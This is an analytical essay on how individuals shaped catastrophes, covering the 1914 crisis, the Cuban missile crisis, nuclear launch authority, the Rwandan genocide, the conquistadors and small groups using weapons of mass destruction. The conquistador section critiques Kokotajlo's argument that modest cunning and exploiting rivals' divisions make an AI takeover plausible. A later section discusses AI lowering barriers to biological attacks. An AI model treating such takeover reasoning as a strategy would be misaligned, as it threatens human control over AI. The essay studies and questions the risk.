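In *The role of necessary conditions in the outbreak of World War I*, the political scientist Jack Levy looks for choices that could have prevented the war. Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary on 5 and 6 July, and its leaders assumed that Britain would stay out. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, did not warn them against this assumption until 29 July, the day after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Levy thinks an informal warning before the Austrian ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July, or perhaps as late as 27 July, would have led Germany to restrain its ally.

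Grey waited because he feared that a clear commitment would encourage Russia to take risks, and because about three-quarters of the Liberal cabinet opposed British involvement in a war. Another foreign secretary would have faced the same cabinet, so Grey was probably more replaceable than the importance of his warning suggests.

Austria-Hungary might also have kept the war local by attacking Serbia at once, while other governments still sympathised. But Conrad needed two weeks to mobilise, many soldiers were away on harvest leave, and the Hungarian prime minister opposed war until 14 July. The government then delayed its ultimatum until the French president was leaving Russia, so that he could not encourage the Russians in person to resist it.

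After these delays the Austrian foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, rushed the declaration of war. Conrad had wanted to wait until about 12 August, when his troops could fight. Meanwhile the Kaiser decided that Serbia's conciliatory reply had removed every reason for war, and proposed that Austria-Hungary occupy only Belgrade while the great powers negotiated. Berchtold said it was too late to change course. Levy thinks a later declaration would have improved the chances of peace only slightly, because Austria-Hungary's mobilisation threatened Russia more than the declaration did.

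### What a later war would have needed

Without the assassination, a general war would have required another serious quarrel while the dangerous conditions lasted. With Franz Ferdinand still alive, Austria-Hungary would have had to choose war, Germany to support it, and Russia to refuse to back down.

Between 1905 and 1914 Europe went through two crises over Morocco, one over Bosnia and two Balkan wars. To use invented numbers, if one such crisis happened every year and each had a 10 percent chance of becoming a general war, the chance of war would be 27 percent over three years and 65 percent over ten. With a 30 percent chance per crisis, these figures would rise to 66 and 97 percent. Much of the disagreement between Lebow and the structuralists therefore depends on whether the danger would have faded by 1917.

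The five earlier crises are some evidence against the higher figure. If each had carried a 30 percent risk of general war, all five would have ended without one only about 17 percent of the time. But the risk may have been growing, since each crisis left some government determined not to give way again. The war of 1914 probably depended on the assassination. It is much less clear that Europe would have avoided a general war for another ten years without it, though a war that began in 1917 might have had a different course and death toll.

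### Kennedy and his advisers

On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. His military chiefs and several civilian advisers wanted a large air strike, and Kennedy at first expected to bomb the missile sites. Within a few days he chose a naval blockade instead, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to reconsider. On 27 October a Soviet missile brought down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy put off the air strike that his advisers had planned to order in response. That evening his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its own missiles from Turkey. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

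The proposed air strike was more dangerous than its supporters knew. American intelligence thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were more than 40,000, and they had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that they could have used against an invasion.

Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings, so we know what other powerful people recommended when they had the same information. Their recommendations are unusually good evidence that a different president might have attacked, though advisers may speak more boldly than they would act if the decision were theirs. Kennedy changed his mind about an air strike within days, and someone else might have done so too.

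Kennedy also helped cause the crisis. In 1961 he backed a failed invasion of Cuba by exiles, which gave Khrushchev a reason to defend the island. He also went ahead with the missiles in Turkey that Eisenhower had promised. If he had acted differently in 1961, he might not have faced the choice he did in 1962. A peaceful end depended equally on Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

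### Submarine B-59

Also on 27 October, the crews of American destroyers tried to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface near the blockade line by dropping small explosive charges around it. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute in Washington, the crews of the Soviet submarines near Cuba also faced extreme heat and equipment breakdowns.

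The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on B-59. He recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow, thought war might have begun, and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, helped calm him, and Savitsky decided to surface. The National Interest's *Exposed* reports that the captain and the political officer could normally have approved a launch on their own, but that Arkhipov happened to be on board and his post entitled him to a say.

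The evidence that Arkhipov saved the world by casting the only vote against firing is weaker than popular versions suggest. The National Security Archive calls Orlov's description of Savitsky's order controversial. At a 1997 conference, Arkhipov played down his own role and how close Savitsky had come to firing. He described a different danger after B-59 surfaced, when an American plane's searchlights blinded the men on the bridge. He thought Savitsky could have dived by instinct and then assumed that the Americans were attacking.

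The Archive nevertheless thinks Arkhipov's account implicitly confirms that Savitsky could have used the torpedo that night. Peace News, a British pacifist paper, argues that the recollections of two other Soviet officers, Leonenko and Mikhailov, do not clearly contradict Orlov's. All three officers say Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied while B-59 was submerged and then changed his mind. It is therefore fairly likely that he considered firing it, but less certain that he would have fired it without Arkhipov.

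### Petrov and the other safeguards

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983, when a satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted that a real attack would involve so few missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

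Petrov later said that his colleagues were all professional soldiers trained to follow orders, and that a different officer might have reported an attack. He may have been right, but his job was to pass on warnings, and he had no authority to launch anything. For a report to lead to a launch, his superiors would have had to believe it even though radar did not confirm it, and the Soviet leadership would have had to order retaliation.

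We tend to hear about the person who refused and seldom about the safeguards that might have worked if that person had given way. This is partly because once one safeguard stops an accident, nobody finds out whether the later ones would have worked. People also find stories about a brave officer more interesting than stories about an empty radar screen.

Arkhipov could have been extremely important without being the last safeguard against nuclear war. Suppose that Savitsky had overruled him, and that three things still had to go wrong before a nuclear war began: the crew had to fire the torpedo successfully, the United States had to respond with nuclear weapons, and the two governments had to fail to stop the fighting at that point. If each had an even chance of happening, the chance of a nuclear war was one in eight. If the war would have killed 100 million people, removing that risk would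 have saved 12.5 million lives on average. History Hit's *Vasili Arkhipov* reports Robert Kennedy's recollection that the president worried that depth charges would provoke a nuclear strike, so the president might have responded cautiously to one.

We could also be underestimating the danger. Orlov's story became widely known only in 2002, forty years after the event, and other governments or navies may have kept worse incidents secret. The lack of a nuclear war so far is also less reassuring than we might like, because if one had happened, many of the people who would study its causes would be dead.

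### Who can order a launch

Nuclear weapons give the holders of certain posts enormous power because other people have already built the weapons, trained the crews and prepared the plans. A new American president takes over all of these on the first day in office and needs no unusual skill to use them. Hitler, by contrast, needed years to build a following and bring the army and ministries under his control.

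The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike to a policy that the National Security Council adopted in 1948. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* explains that the policy is partly meant to prevent a launch by a rogue commander. In Torres's example of people with buttons that could destroy the world, this reduces the number of buttons but makes everyone depend more on the one person who still has one.

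The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, describes how a launch would work.

1. If warning systems detect a possible attack, the president holds an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders.
2. The president chooses a response, either from a book of prepared plans or, if there is time, from new options.
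3. The president proves his identity with codes on a card that he reportedly always carries, and sends the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces.
4. Strategic Command prepares the weapons and carries out the order.

The US president can order a nuclear attack, even before anyone else has used nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to discussion and changes to the order than to refusal.

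Missiles from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the warning, review the options and decide. Critics point to false warnings during the Cold War and want to remove the option of launching so quickly. Defenders of the option reply that the president can choose to wait, and that nobody is likely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack.

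The time pressure is a good reason not to require a vote of Congress while missiles are on their way, but it doesn't justify letting one person start a nuclear war when there is time to consult others. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2025 to restrict the first use of nuclear weapons.

### The seizure of the Rwandan state

Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, belonged to the Hutu majority. Since 1990 his government had been fighting the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army of mainly Tutsi refugees, and in August 1993 he signed an agreement to share power. On 6 April 1994 someone shot down his plane, and it is still unclear who. The political scientist Scott Straus leaned towards blaming the RPF, according to Shaw's *Review of Straus, The Order of Genocide, in World Politics, 2007*. Experts working for French judges concluded in 2012 that the missile probably came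 from the area of a government army camp.

The next morning, soldiers killed the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, a moderate Hutu. They also murdered other politicians who might have obstructed a takeover. Colonel Théoneste Bagosora, a senior official in the defence ministry, played a leading part in the takeover, and within three days he and his allies had installed a government of hardliners. By the time the RPF defeated that government in July, at least 500,000 Tutsis were dead.

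The hardliners had leverage because they controlled key army units and militias. They also killed potential successors to the president who did not share their aims, so that those who took over would. This fits Valentino's view that small groups of leaders usually initiate mass killing. But historians disagree about how much the hardliners had planned. Adelman, a critic of Straus, says nearly all the evidence indicates that the first roadblocks in Kigali, the capital, went up within half an hour of the crash, which suggests preparation. Straus treats the roadblocks as a response to RPF troops leaving their barracks the next day. The international tribunal for Rwanda convicted Bagosora of genocide in 2008 but acquitted him of conspiring before 6 April to commit it.

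Even if the president's plane had not been attacked, something else would quite likely have triggered the genocide. Local officials and militias had already organised several massacres of Tutsis since 1990. In October 1993 Tutsi officers in neighbouring Burundi had murdered that country's Hutu president, which strengthened the extremists in Rwanda. The peace agreement also threatened the hardliners' power, so they had a motive for a coup even if the president lived. But the attack killed the president, angered his supporters and helped restart the war at once. Without it, the hardliners might have had to overthrow a Hutu president themselves, and many of the Hutus who followed them might then have resisted.

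### What the killers said

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus reports a survey of 210 convicted men who had confessed to taking part in the genocide. He chose them at random in 15 prisons in 2002. Most said they had joined after someone asked them in person, usually an official, another prominent figure or a group of violent men. These groups went from house to house, or recruited at markets, bars and public meetings.

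Straus estimates that 14 to 17 percent of Hutu men took part in the violence. Shaw reports that most of them were in their thirties and that fear of other Hutus was their most common motive. Prisoners who describe their motives have a reason to say that others forced them. But recruitment by household would explain why so many were settled men rather than teenagers, and Straus could check that pattern against the men's ages.

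Straus argues that three conditions made the genocide possible. The war made killing seem like self-defence, the state could mobilise people even in remote villages, and an ideology treated every Tutsi as an ally of the RPF. He believes there would have been no genocide without the war. On this account, a few men in Kigali could start the killing because they had taken over a state that was already very good at mobilising villagers.

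### How much the radio mattered

In Rwanda, the radio station RTLM, founded by Hutu extremists, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) measures the station's effect by using the hills that blocked its signal to some villages. Whether a hill stood between a village and a transmitter should be unrelated to how violent the village would have been without the broadcasts.

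He calculated reception in 1,065 villages and compared villages in the same district, adjusting for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted. In villages with full coverage, this number was 62 to 69 percent higher than in similar villages without coverage. Reception of the national station, Radio Rwanda, which was much less extreme, had no significant effect.

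Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM caused about 10 percent of all participation, or 51,000 of roughly 510,000 people prosecuted. It accounted for 29 percent of participation in organised militia violence but only 6.5 percent of participation by other civilians. Most of the effect on militias came from broadcasts received in neighbouring villages, perhaps because militia members who heard them then recruited people nearby.

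Straus is more sceptical about the radio. About 85 percent of the men who answered his question said it had not led them to take part, and none named it as the main reason. Most surviving recordings of the worst broadcasts date from after mid-May, when most victims were already dead. But the two sets of findings differ less than they seem to, because about 15 percent of the men said the radio did influence them, and these men tended to have committed more violence. Straus also concludes that RTLM encouraged some local leaders, who then recruited others. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* notes that an estimate of the radio's effect does not refute Straus's point that the broadcasts mattered only in a wider context of violence.

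FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, published a more direct challenge, Gordon Danning's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*. Danning argues that radio reception is a poor measure of listening, because Rwandans often gathered where the signal was good. He also found that Yanagizawa-Drott's model predicted violence almost as well without reception as with it.

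Danning's second finding is a reason to treat the 10 percent figure with caution, though a factor can have a real effect without improving predictions much. His first objection could mean that the true effect was larger. If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, the comparison would leave out some of the violence the radio caused there. It would also leave out any effect that was the same everywhere, as with Hitler's speeches.

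### Where the killing stalled

In some areas local officials tried to prevent the violence. Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana, the only Tutsi prefect in Rwanda, kept most of the southern region of Butare calm for nearly two weeks. The new government then dismissed him. Its president came to Butare and urged people to get to "work", and large massacres soon followed. Habyalimana was later killed too. He saved lives while he held his post, but the men who controlled the central government could replace him.

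They could not do the same in Giti, the only commune under government control at the start where no genocide took place. Straus found that the RPF's arrival in a neighbouring commune had interrupted the escalation in Giti. He concluded that foreign troops could also have made a difference elsewhere, but only if they had come very quickly.

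## Small expeditions that overthrew empires: Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Early in the sixteenth century, the Spaniards Cortés and Pizarro and the Portuguese commander Albuquerque defeated much larger powers with only a few hundred or a thousand men of their own. They held no office in the places they attacked, whereas Kennedy already commanded an army before his crisis began and Bagosora worked inside the state he seized. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that a modest advantage in technology and cunning was enough for them, and that this makes a takeover by AI more plausible than many people think.

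### The argument

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave later in 2020, Kokotajlo says he thinks the conquistadors are counterexamples to the view that an actor starting with almost no resources could take over only with godlike technology or intelligence. On that view, the actor would have to be stronger than everyone else combined. The conquistadors succeeded even though they had a tiny share of the world's resources, had technology and cunning only somewhat better than their opponents', knew little about the places they invaded, and fought among themselves.

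Kokotajlo attributes their success to cunning after ruling out other explanations. One brilliant or lucky conqueror would not be surprising, but three from the same corner of Europe within a few decades can't all have been exceptionally talented or lucky. Technology helped, but armoured men could still be killed and gunpowder was scarce. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then left. He thinks they would have lacked the Spaniards' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century.

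However, the thought experiment does not isolate the effect of cunning. Local warriors would also have lacked ships to bring reinforcements and would have belonged to one of the rival cities, so the others might not have trusted them. Kokotajlo himself suggests that claiming to represent a great king may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro a hearing.

He acknowledges that he is not a historian, that he had not studied the cases in detail when he wrote, and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI. After readers objected that he had neglected disease, he added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos. He withdrew that qualification after reading three long history books.

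### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men and a little over a dozen horses. He was defying Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, who had cancelled the expedition. In November the Aztec emperor, Montezuma, let the Spaniards into his island capital, Tenochtitlan, which had perhaps 200,000 inhabitants. They later took him prisoner, the city rose against them, and they fled on 30 June 1520 with heavy losses. They came back with a huge indigenous army, led mainly by the city of Tlaxcala, and the capital fell on 13 August 1521. According to The New York Review of Books, the historian Matthew Restall found that between 2,600 and 3,000 Spaniards landed during the war, many more than in the legend, that 980 were in the city when it fell, and that about two-thirds died.

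Francisco Pizarro marched into the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men, 62 of them on horseback. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother in a civil war. He came to meet Pizarro at Cajamarca with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed, while an army that Spaniards put at 40,000 to 80,000 camped nearby. The Spaniards ambushed the attendants, killed a great many and captured Atahualpa. They collected a ransom for him but killed him anyway. In November 1533 they entered the Inca capital, Cuzco, with the help of Incas who had opposed Atahualpa. Their puppet emperor, Manco Inca, rebelled in 1536 and destroyed several columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco. The last Inca stronghold fell in 1572.

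Afonso de Albuquerque sailed to the Indian Ocean in 1506 to seize ports and help Portugal control the region's trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He took Goa, on India's west coast, in early 1510 with help from a Hindu corsair named Timoji, lost it to the sultan of Bijapur within months, and retook it that November. In 1511 he captured Malacca, a wealthy city-state on the route to China. He failed to capture Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513, and secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515, although Kokotajlo says that he had completed his plan by 1513.

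### Who did the fighting

Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) argues against the idea that a handful of exceptional Spaniards conquered the Americas. He attributes the outcome to a combination of factors, including epidemic disease, indigenous disunity and steel weapons. According to Publishers Weekly, he views the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples.

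Restall's estimates for Tenochtitlan support his argument. According to the New York Review of Books, he estimates that one in 200 of the attackers was Spanish and that the attackers outnumbered the Aztec army five to one. With 980 Spaniards, that implies roughly 196,000 attackers and 39,000 defenders. Kokotajlo gives the defenders 80,000 to 300,000 warriors, and nobody has a reliable count. But if Restall is even roughly right, the larger army won, and it is misleading to compare 500 Spaniards with an empire of millions.

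Kokotajlo accepts that about 98 percent of Cortés's army was indigenous, but he sees these allies as evidence of Spanish capability rather than an alternative explanation for the conquest, because he considers exploiting an enemy's divisions a skill. He describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle, because people want to back whoever they expect others to back.

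This is a good answer to the view that the allies made Cortés irrelevant, but Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades and did not need a foreigner to identify its enemy. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reports that Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies" because local leaders often started these alliances themselves. The Tlaxcalans were also using the Spaniards, and at the time they may well have thought they had the better of the bargain.

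We also know about Cortés's cunning largely from his own account. He wrote to the king of Spain to justify an illegal expedition, so he had good reason to make himself look in control. In his version, he ruled the empire for months through a captive Montezuma. Not Even Past, a history site, questions how about 250 badly injured Spaniards could have expected to rule millions that way. Restall thinks Montezuma was in charge until shortly before the fighting began and had chosen to keep the Spaniards close. But The New York Review of Books criticises Restall for ignoring other witnesses, some hostile to Cortés, who also said that Montezuma had accepted the Spanish king as his overlord.

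### Disease and the Inca succession

Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, apparently with the force that Velázquez sent to arrest Cortés. Kokotajlo points out that by the time it struck, Montezuma was dead and the Spaniards had fled Tenochtitlan. Disease therefore can't explain how Cortés won his first allies or first entered the city. Smallpox killed his allies as well as his enemies, and the Spaniards still had to fight their way back in. It may have mattered more during the siege, because it had killed Montezuma's successor and many of the defenders.

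Kokotajlo also argues that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90 percent, they would still have been vastly stronger than the Spaniards. This assumes that a state loses strength in proportion to its population, but an epidemic can weaken a state more than that by killing its leaders. In about 1526, an epidemic that many historians identify as smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir. Two of his other sons then fought the civil war that was just ending when Pizarro arrived. Pizarro's opportunity therefore depended partly on two deaths that he did not cause.

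Kokotajlo's best reply to the objection about disease is that disease did not help Albuquerque, which shows that a small force can win important victories without an epidemic. But Albuquerque's campaign is a poor example of a few men taking over an empire by themselves. He captured ports, which his ships could supply and defend, and did not overthrow any of the large inland states. He was also the king's governor for most of the campaign, and Portugal sent a fleet to India almost every year.

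Disease probably mattered most after the fighting. When Tenochtitlan fell, the Spaniards had too few men to govern their conquest, and indigenous nobles kept running the cities. Over the next eighty years, epidemics and forced labour reduced the population by about 90 percent while Spanish settlers kept arriving. Kokotajlo accepts that disease may have helped the Spaniards betray their allies and dominate the region. The population decline and Spanish settlement continued for decades after Cortés died in 1547, so his skill as a commander can explain little of either.

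This population loss was a far greater catastrophe than the war, and something like it would probably have happened without Cortés. Smallpox was already in the Caribbean, and almost any lasting contact would have brought it to Mexico. A different conqueror might have saved many lives by working the survivors less brutally, but the population would still have had no immunity to the disease.

### The expeditions that failed

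Kokotajlo denies that the conquistadors had many failures and a few successes. When asked at his talk about failed conquistadors, he said that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He added that this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro, and that the Americas had no other empires as large as the Aztec and Inca ones.

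Several of the failures were more serious. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Velázquez had sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto, one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men and over 200 horses, a much stronger force than Pizarro's. He died three years later without conquering anything, and about half of his men died too. Dyck describes two other ventures. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela only from 1528 to 1556. Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought under Cortés, set out in 1534 to seize the north of the Inca empire, but he lost many people in the snow of the Andes and found that a rival Spaniard had got there first.

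De Soto had steel, horses and experience at least as good as Pizarro's, so his failure suggests that these were not enough. One important difference is that Pizarro attacked an empire with a single ruler, whose subjects were used to obeying orders and paying tribute. By seizing the ruler, he gained some control over this existing system. De Soto also took local chiefs hostage, but none of them could command a whole region. The Maya of Yucatán, who had no single ruler either, drove out the Spaniards in the 1530s, and the last independent Maya kingdom did not fall until 1697. Kokotajlo is right that there was no third empire to attack, but this narrows his conclusion, because it means the most dramatic conquests depended on the victims having centralised states.

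The failures also show how much depended on the number of attempts. Velázquez had sent expeditions to the Mexican coast in 1517 and 1518 before he chose Cortés, and Pizarro reached the Inca heartland only on his third voyage south. To use invented numbers, if thirty expeditions set out and each had a 10 percent chance of spectacular success, we should expect three successes and a 96 percent chance of at least one, even if all the commanders were equally able. Anyone who studied only the winners would find bold plans and narrow escapes, and could easily mistake these for the reasons they won.

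### How much was skill

In the revised view, Cortés himself hardly mattered. Restall, quoted in the New York Review of Books, describes him as "an ordinary man of ordinary abilities" during his years in the Caribbean. In *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero. The Posthumous Faces of Hernando Cortés*, Restall (2016) says the only exceptional thing about him in the war was that he survived it. Stefan Rinke, whom Dyck also reviews, grants him charisma and a talent for organisation but sees him as typical of the minor nobles seeking their fortunes in the Americas.

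In Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), the art historian Samuel Edgerton complains that Restall goes too far and underrates both horses and personal daring. Restall had written that if Columbus had not reached America, some other navigator would have done so within a decade. Edgerton asks whether any number of other painters could then have painted the Sistine Chapel ceiling. The comparison is as weak as James's use of a second Shakespeare against Engels, because many captains were competing to find and conquer rich lands.

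The fight with Narváez in 1520 is better evidence of Cortés's ability. Narváez, who would have replaced Cortés if he had won, had the same technology, about twice as many men and the governor's support. Cortés left part of his force in Tenochtitlan, surprised Narváez on the coast, defeated him and persuaded most of his soldiers to change sides. Neither disease nor indigenous disunity decided the result. This was only one battle, and Cortés's march to Honduras a few years later was a disaster. But it is hard to believe that every Spanish captain would have done as well in his position.

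Guatemala gives some idea of what a substitute commander could do. Pedro de Alvarado is often called its conqueror, but he spent only about six and a half years there between 1523 and 1541. Dyck reports that Alvarado's brother Jorge brought more of the country under Spanish control than Pedro did, with indigenous soldiers from Mexico who far outnumbered the Spaniards.

Skill probably determined which Spaniard took Tenochtitlan, and may have determined whether the city fell in 1521 or some years later, but it is much less likely to have determined whether the Aztec empire survived. Spain had bases in the Caribbean, ships that kept arriving and plenty of ambitious men, and the Aztecs would still have had neighbours who hated them. If the Aztecs had killed Cortés as he fled in June 1520, they would have gained time to learn how to fight cavalry and perhaps to make peace with Tlaxcala. The Incas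 under Manco learned to ride captured horses and forced captive Spaniards to make gunpowder, but by then the Spaniards already held Cuzco.

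## Groups without a state and weapons of mass destruction

Cortés could not have taken Tenochtitlan without a huge army of allies. Several writers argue that new technology will let a few people, or even one person, kill on that scale without persuading anyone else to join them. If these writers are right, a future mass killer might not need to hold high office, as Stalin did, or win a large following, as Hitler did.

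### Weapons that need only knowledge

Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early version of this argument in *Wired* magazine. He wrote that building nuclear weapons in the twentieth century took rare materials and secret information, and that chemical and biological weapons tended to require large-scale programmes. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups, who would need only knowledge to use them. He worried most about things that copy themselves, because a small release could grow with no further effort from its maker. He added that companies were developing the new technologies to sell, whereas governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories.

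Some of Joy's forecasts were wrong. He thought a breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has built anything like the self-copying assemblers he feared. This is a reason to be cautious about anyone's predicted dates, though it does not refute what he wrote about biology.

In 2002 the British astronomer Martin Rees predicted that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster. He had in mind attacks by terrorists or by individuals with the mentality of people who write computer viruses, as well as accidents, which he called "bioerror".

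The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could try to ban physics or confiscate glass, but the secret would leak or someone would rediscover it, and many cities would be destroyed. Nuclear bombs actually require material that is very hard to produce, which Bostrom thinks was luck, because nobody knew it in advance.

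Nick Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the *apocalyptic residual*. A world where nuclear weapons were easy to make would be in danger even if this group were tiny, because states cannot watch everyone all the time. A more destructive attack can be a serious danger even if it is harder to carry out.

Bostrom claims only that we can't be confident the urn contains no black ball. He also counts an event as devastation only if it is very destructive, such as one that kills 15 percent of the world's population, now more than a billion people.

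### When ability and motive meet

We can break the danger from such people into three parts:

*expected attacks = people able × share of them willing × chance of success*

Here an attack succeeds if it kills at least hundreds of thousands of people. The second term must be the share of *able* people who are willing, which may differ from the share in the general population.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the ability to kill on a massive scale and the motive to do so are negatively correlated. He points out that a person able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such experts seldom want to kill strangers in huge numbers, and people who do want to usually lack the skill or the discipline. Amodei fears that AI will break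 this correlation by giving an expert's ability to anyone who asks for it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people have the training to attempt such an attack. One person in a million in the general population would attempt one in a given decade if able to, but only one in ten million of the trained people would. Each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is then 10,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 0.1, or 0.0001 per decade, which is one every 100,000 years.

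Now suppose AI gives ten million ordinary people the same ability and chance of success. They are as willing to attack as the general population, so the expected number of attacks is 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 0.1, or one per decade. The number of able people has grown about a thousandfold, but the expected number of attacks has grown ten-thousandfold because the newcomers are also ten times as willing as the experts. An analyst who assumed the newcomers were only as willing as the experts would forecast 0.1 attacks per decade.

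The result is equally sensitive to the chance of success. If only one in 10,000 of the newcomers' attempts worked, they would add 0.001 attacks per decade. That is still ten times the original figure, but far below one attack every ten years.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that violent people may not be willing to carry out a biological attack. Someone who would fire a gun into a crowd may not have the patience to work for months on a weapon, even with an AI explaining each step. A biological attack could also infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and does not fit the military fantasies that many violent people have. If only one in fifty of the willing newcomers had the patience, the expected number of attacks in the example would fall from 1 to 0.02 per decade.

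His answer is that some terrorists are very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were, and that the motive only has to arise once. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but that the risk is serious across millions of people over several years. This answer is only partly convincing, because patient terrorists usually want something, such as power or territory, that a spreading disease could ruin for them too. But users would need less patience if an AI did more of the work.

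### Aum Shinrikyo, the anthrax letters and September 11

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the group researchers most often cite as having both the desire to commit mass murder and some of the means. Estimates at the time put its assets as high as a billion dollars and its following in the tens of thousands, though it devoted only a small part of its money and members to weapons. It had scientists and its own laboratories. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive run by any non-state group up to then.

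The biological programme killed nobody, as far as anyone knows. The cult then turned to nerve gas. An attack in the city of Matsumoto killed eight people, and another on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 14 and injured many more. The way the cult worked helps to explain why an organisation with so much money did not kill more people. Its leaders were paranoid and easily distracted, and sometimes dropped the main project to pursue other weapons. Its scientists slept little, ate badly and regularly took LSD.

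Aum may not have belonged to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, whose work FJehn summarises, interviewed members after the subway attack. He concluded that they expected others to start a nuclear war, and wanted to survive it, rebuild the world and hold power in Japan. FJehn also cites research on how groups such as Islamic State used apocalyptic language to attract recruits or keep members in hard times. Counting groups that talk about the end of the world will therefore overstate how many would try to bring it about.

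Some people probably do want to destroy humanity. Eric Harris, one of the two students who carried out the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind, but he lacked the means. He had guns and home-made bombs, and he and his friend killed 13 people.

The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and made seventeen others ill, came from someone with more ability. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone in sending them. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. The sender told recipients in the letters what they contained, and so may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible.

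If the FBI was right, one government employee succeeded where a rich cult had failed. Ivins was highly trained, but he also worked in a well-run laboratory with experienced colleagues and legitimate access to dangerous material, so most of his capability came from a state. Although the case is good evidence that a lone expert can occasionally be willing to carry out such an attack, it gives little reason to think that someone could do the same in a home laboratory.

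The deadliest of these attacks, on 11 September 2001, used no weapon of mass destruction. Nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people by flying airliners into buildings. The wars that the United States then began in Afghanistan and Iraq killed hundreds of thousands. Like Princip in Sarajevo, the hijackers contributed to a catastrophe by provoking a state that could kill far more people than they could. Almost any American president would probably have attacked al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, but the invasion of Iraq depended much more on who was in office.

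### How many hands a weapon needs

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks Joy's fear is misplaced. In *Myth of the Lone Villain*, which he wrote for The Technium in 2012 and later updated, he proposes that one person alone can kill no more people today than two thousand years ago. Weapons experts told him that a single attacker could kill several hundred people at most, and he found no example of anyone who had killed more. In ancient times, one person could already kill that many by arson or by sinking a ship. The September 11 attacks killed about 150 people per hijacker, and fewer per attacker if we count the planners.

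Kelly argues that more powerful technology takes more people to build and run, and that recruiting them creates resistance. If each person who joins a plot has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, a plot of twenty people has a 36 percent chance of staying secret, while a plot of a hundred has less than a 1 percent chance. A state can avoid this problem by making the work legal and paying for it, but a terrorist group can't.

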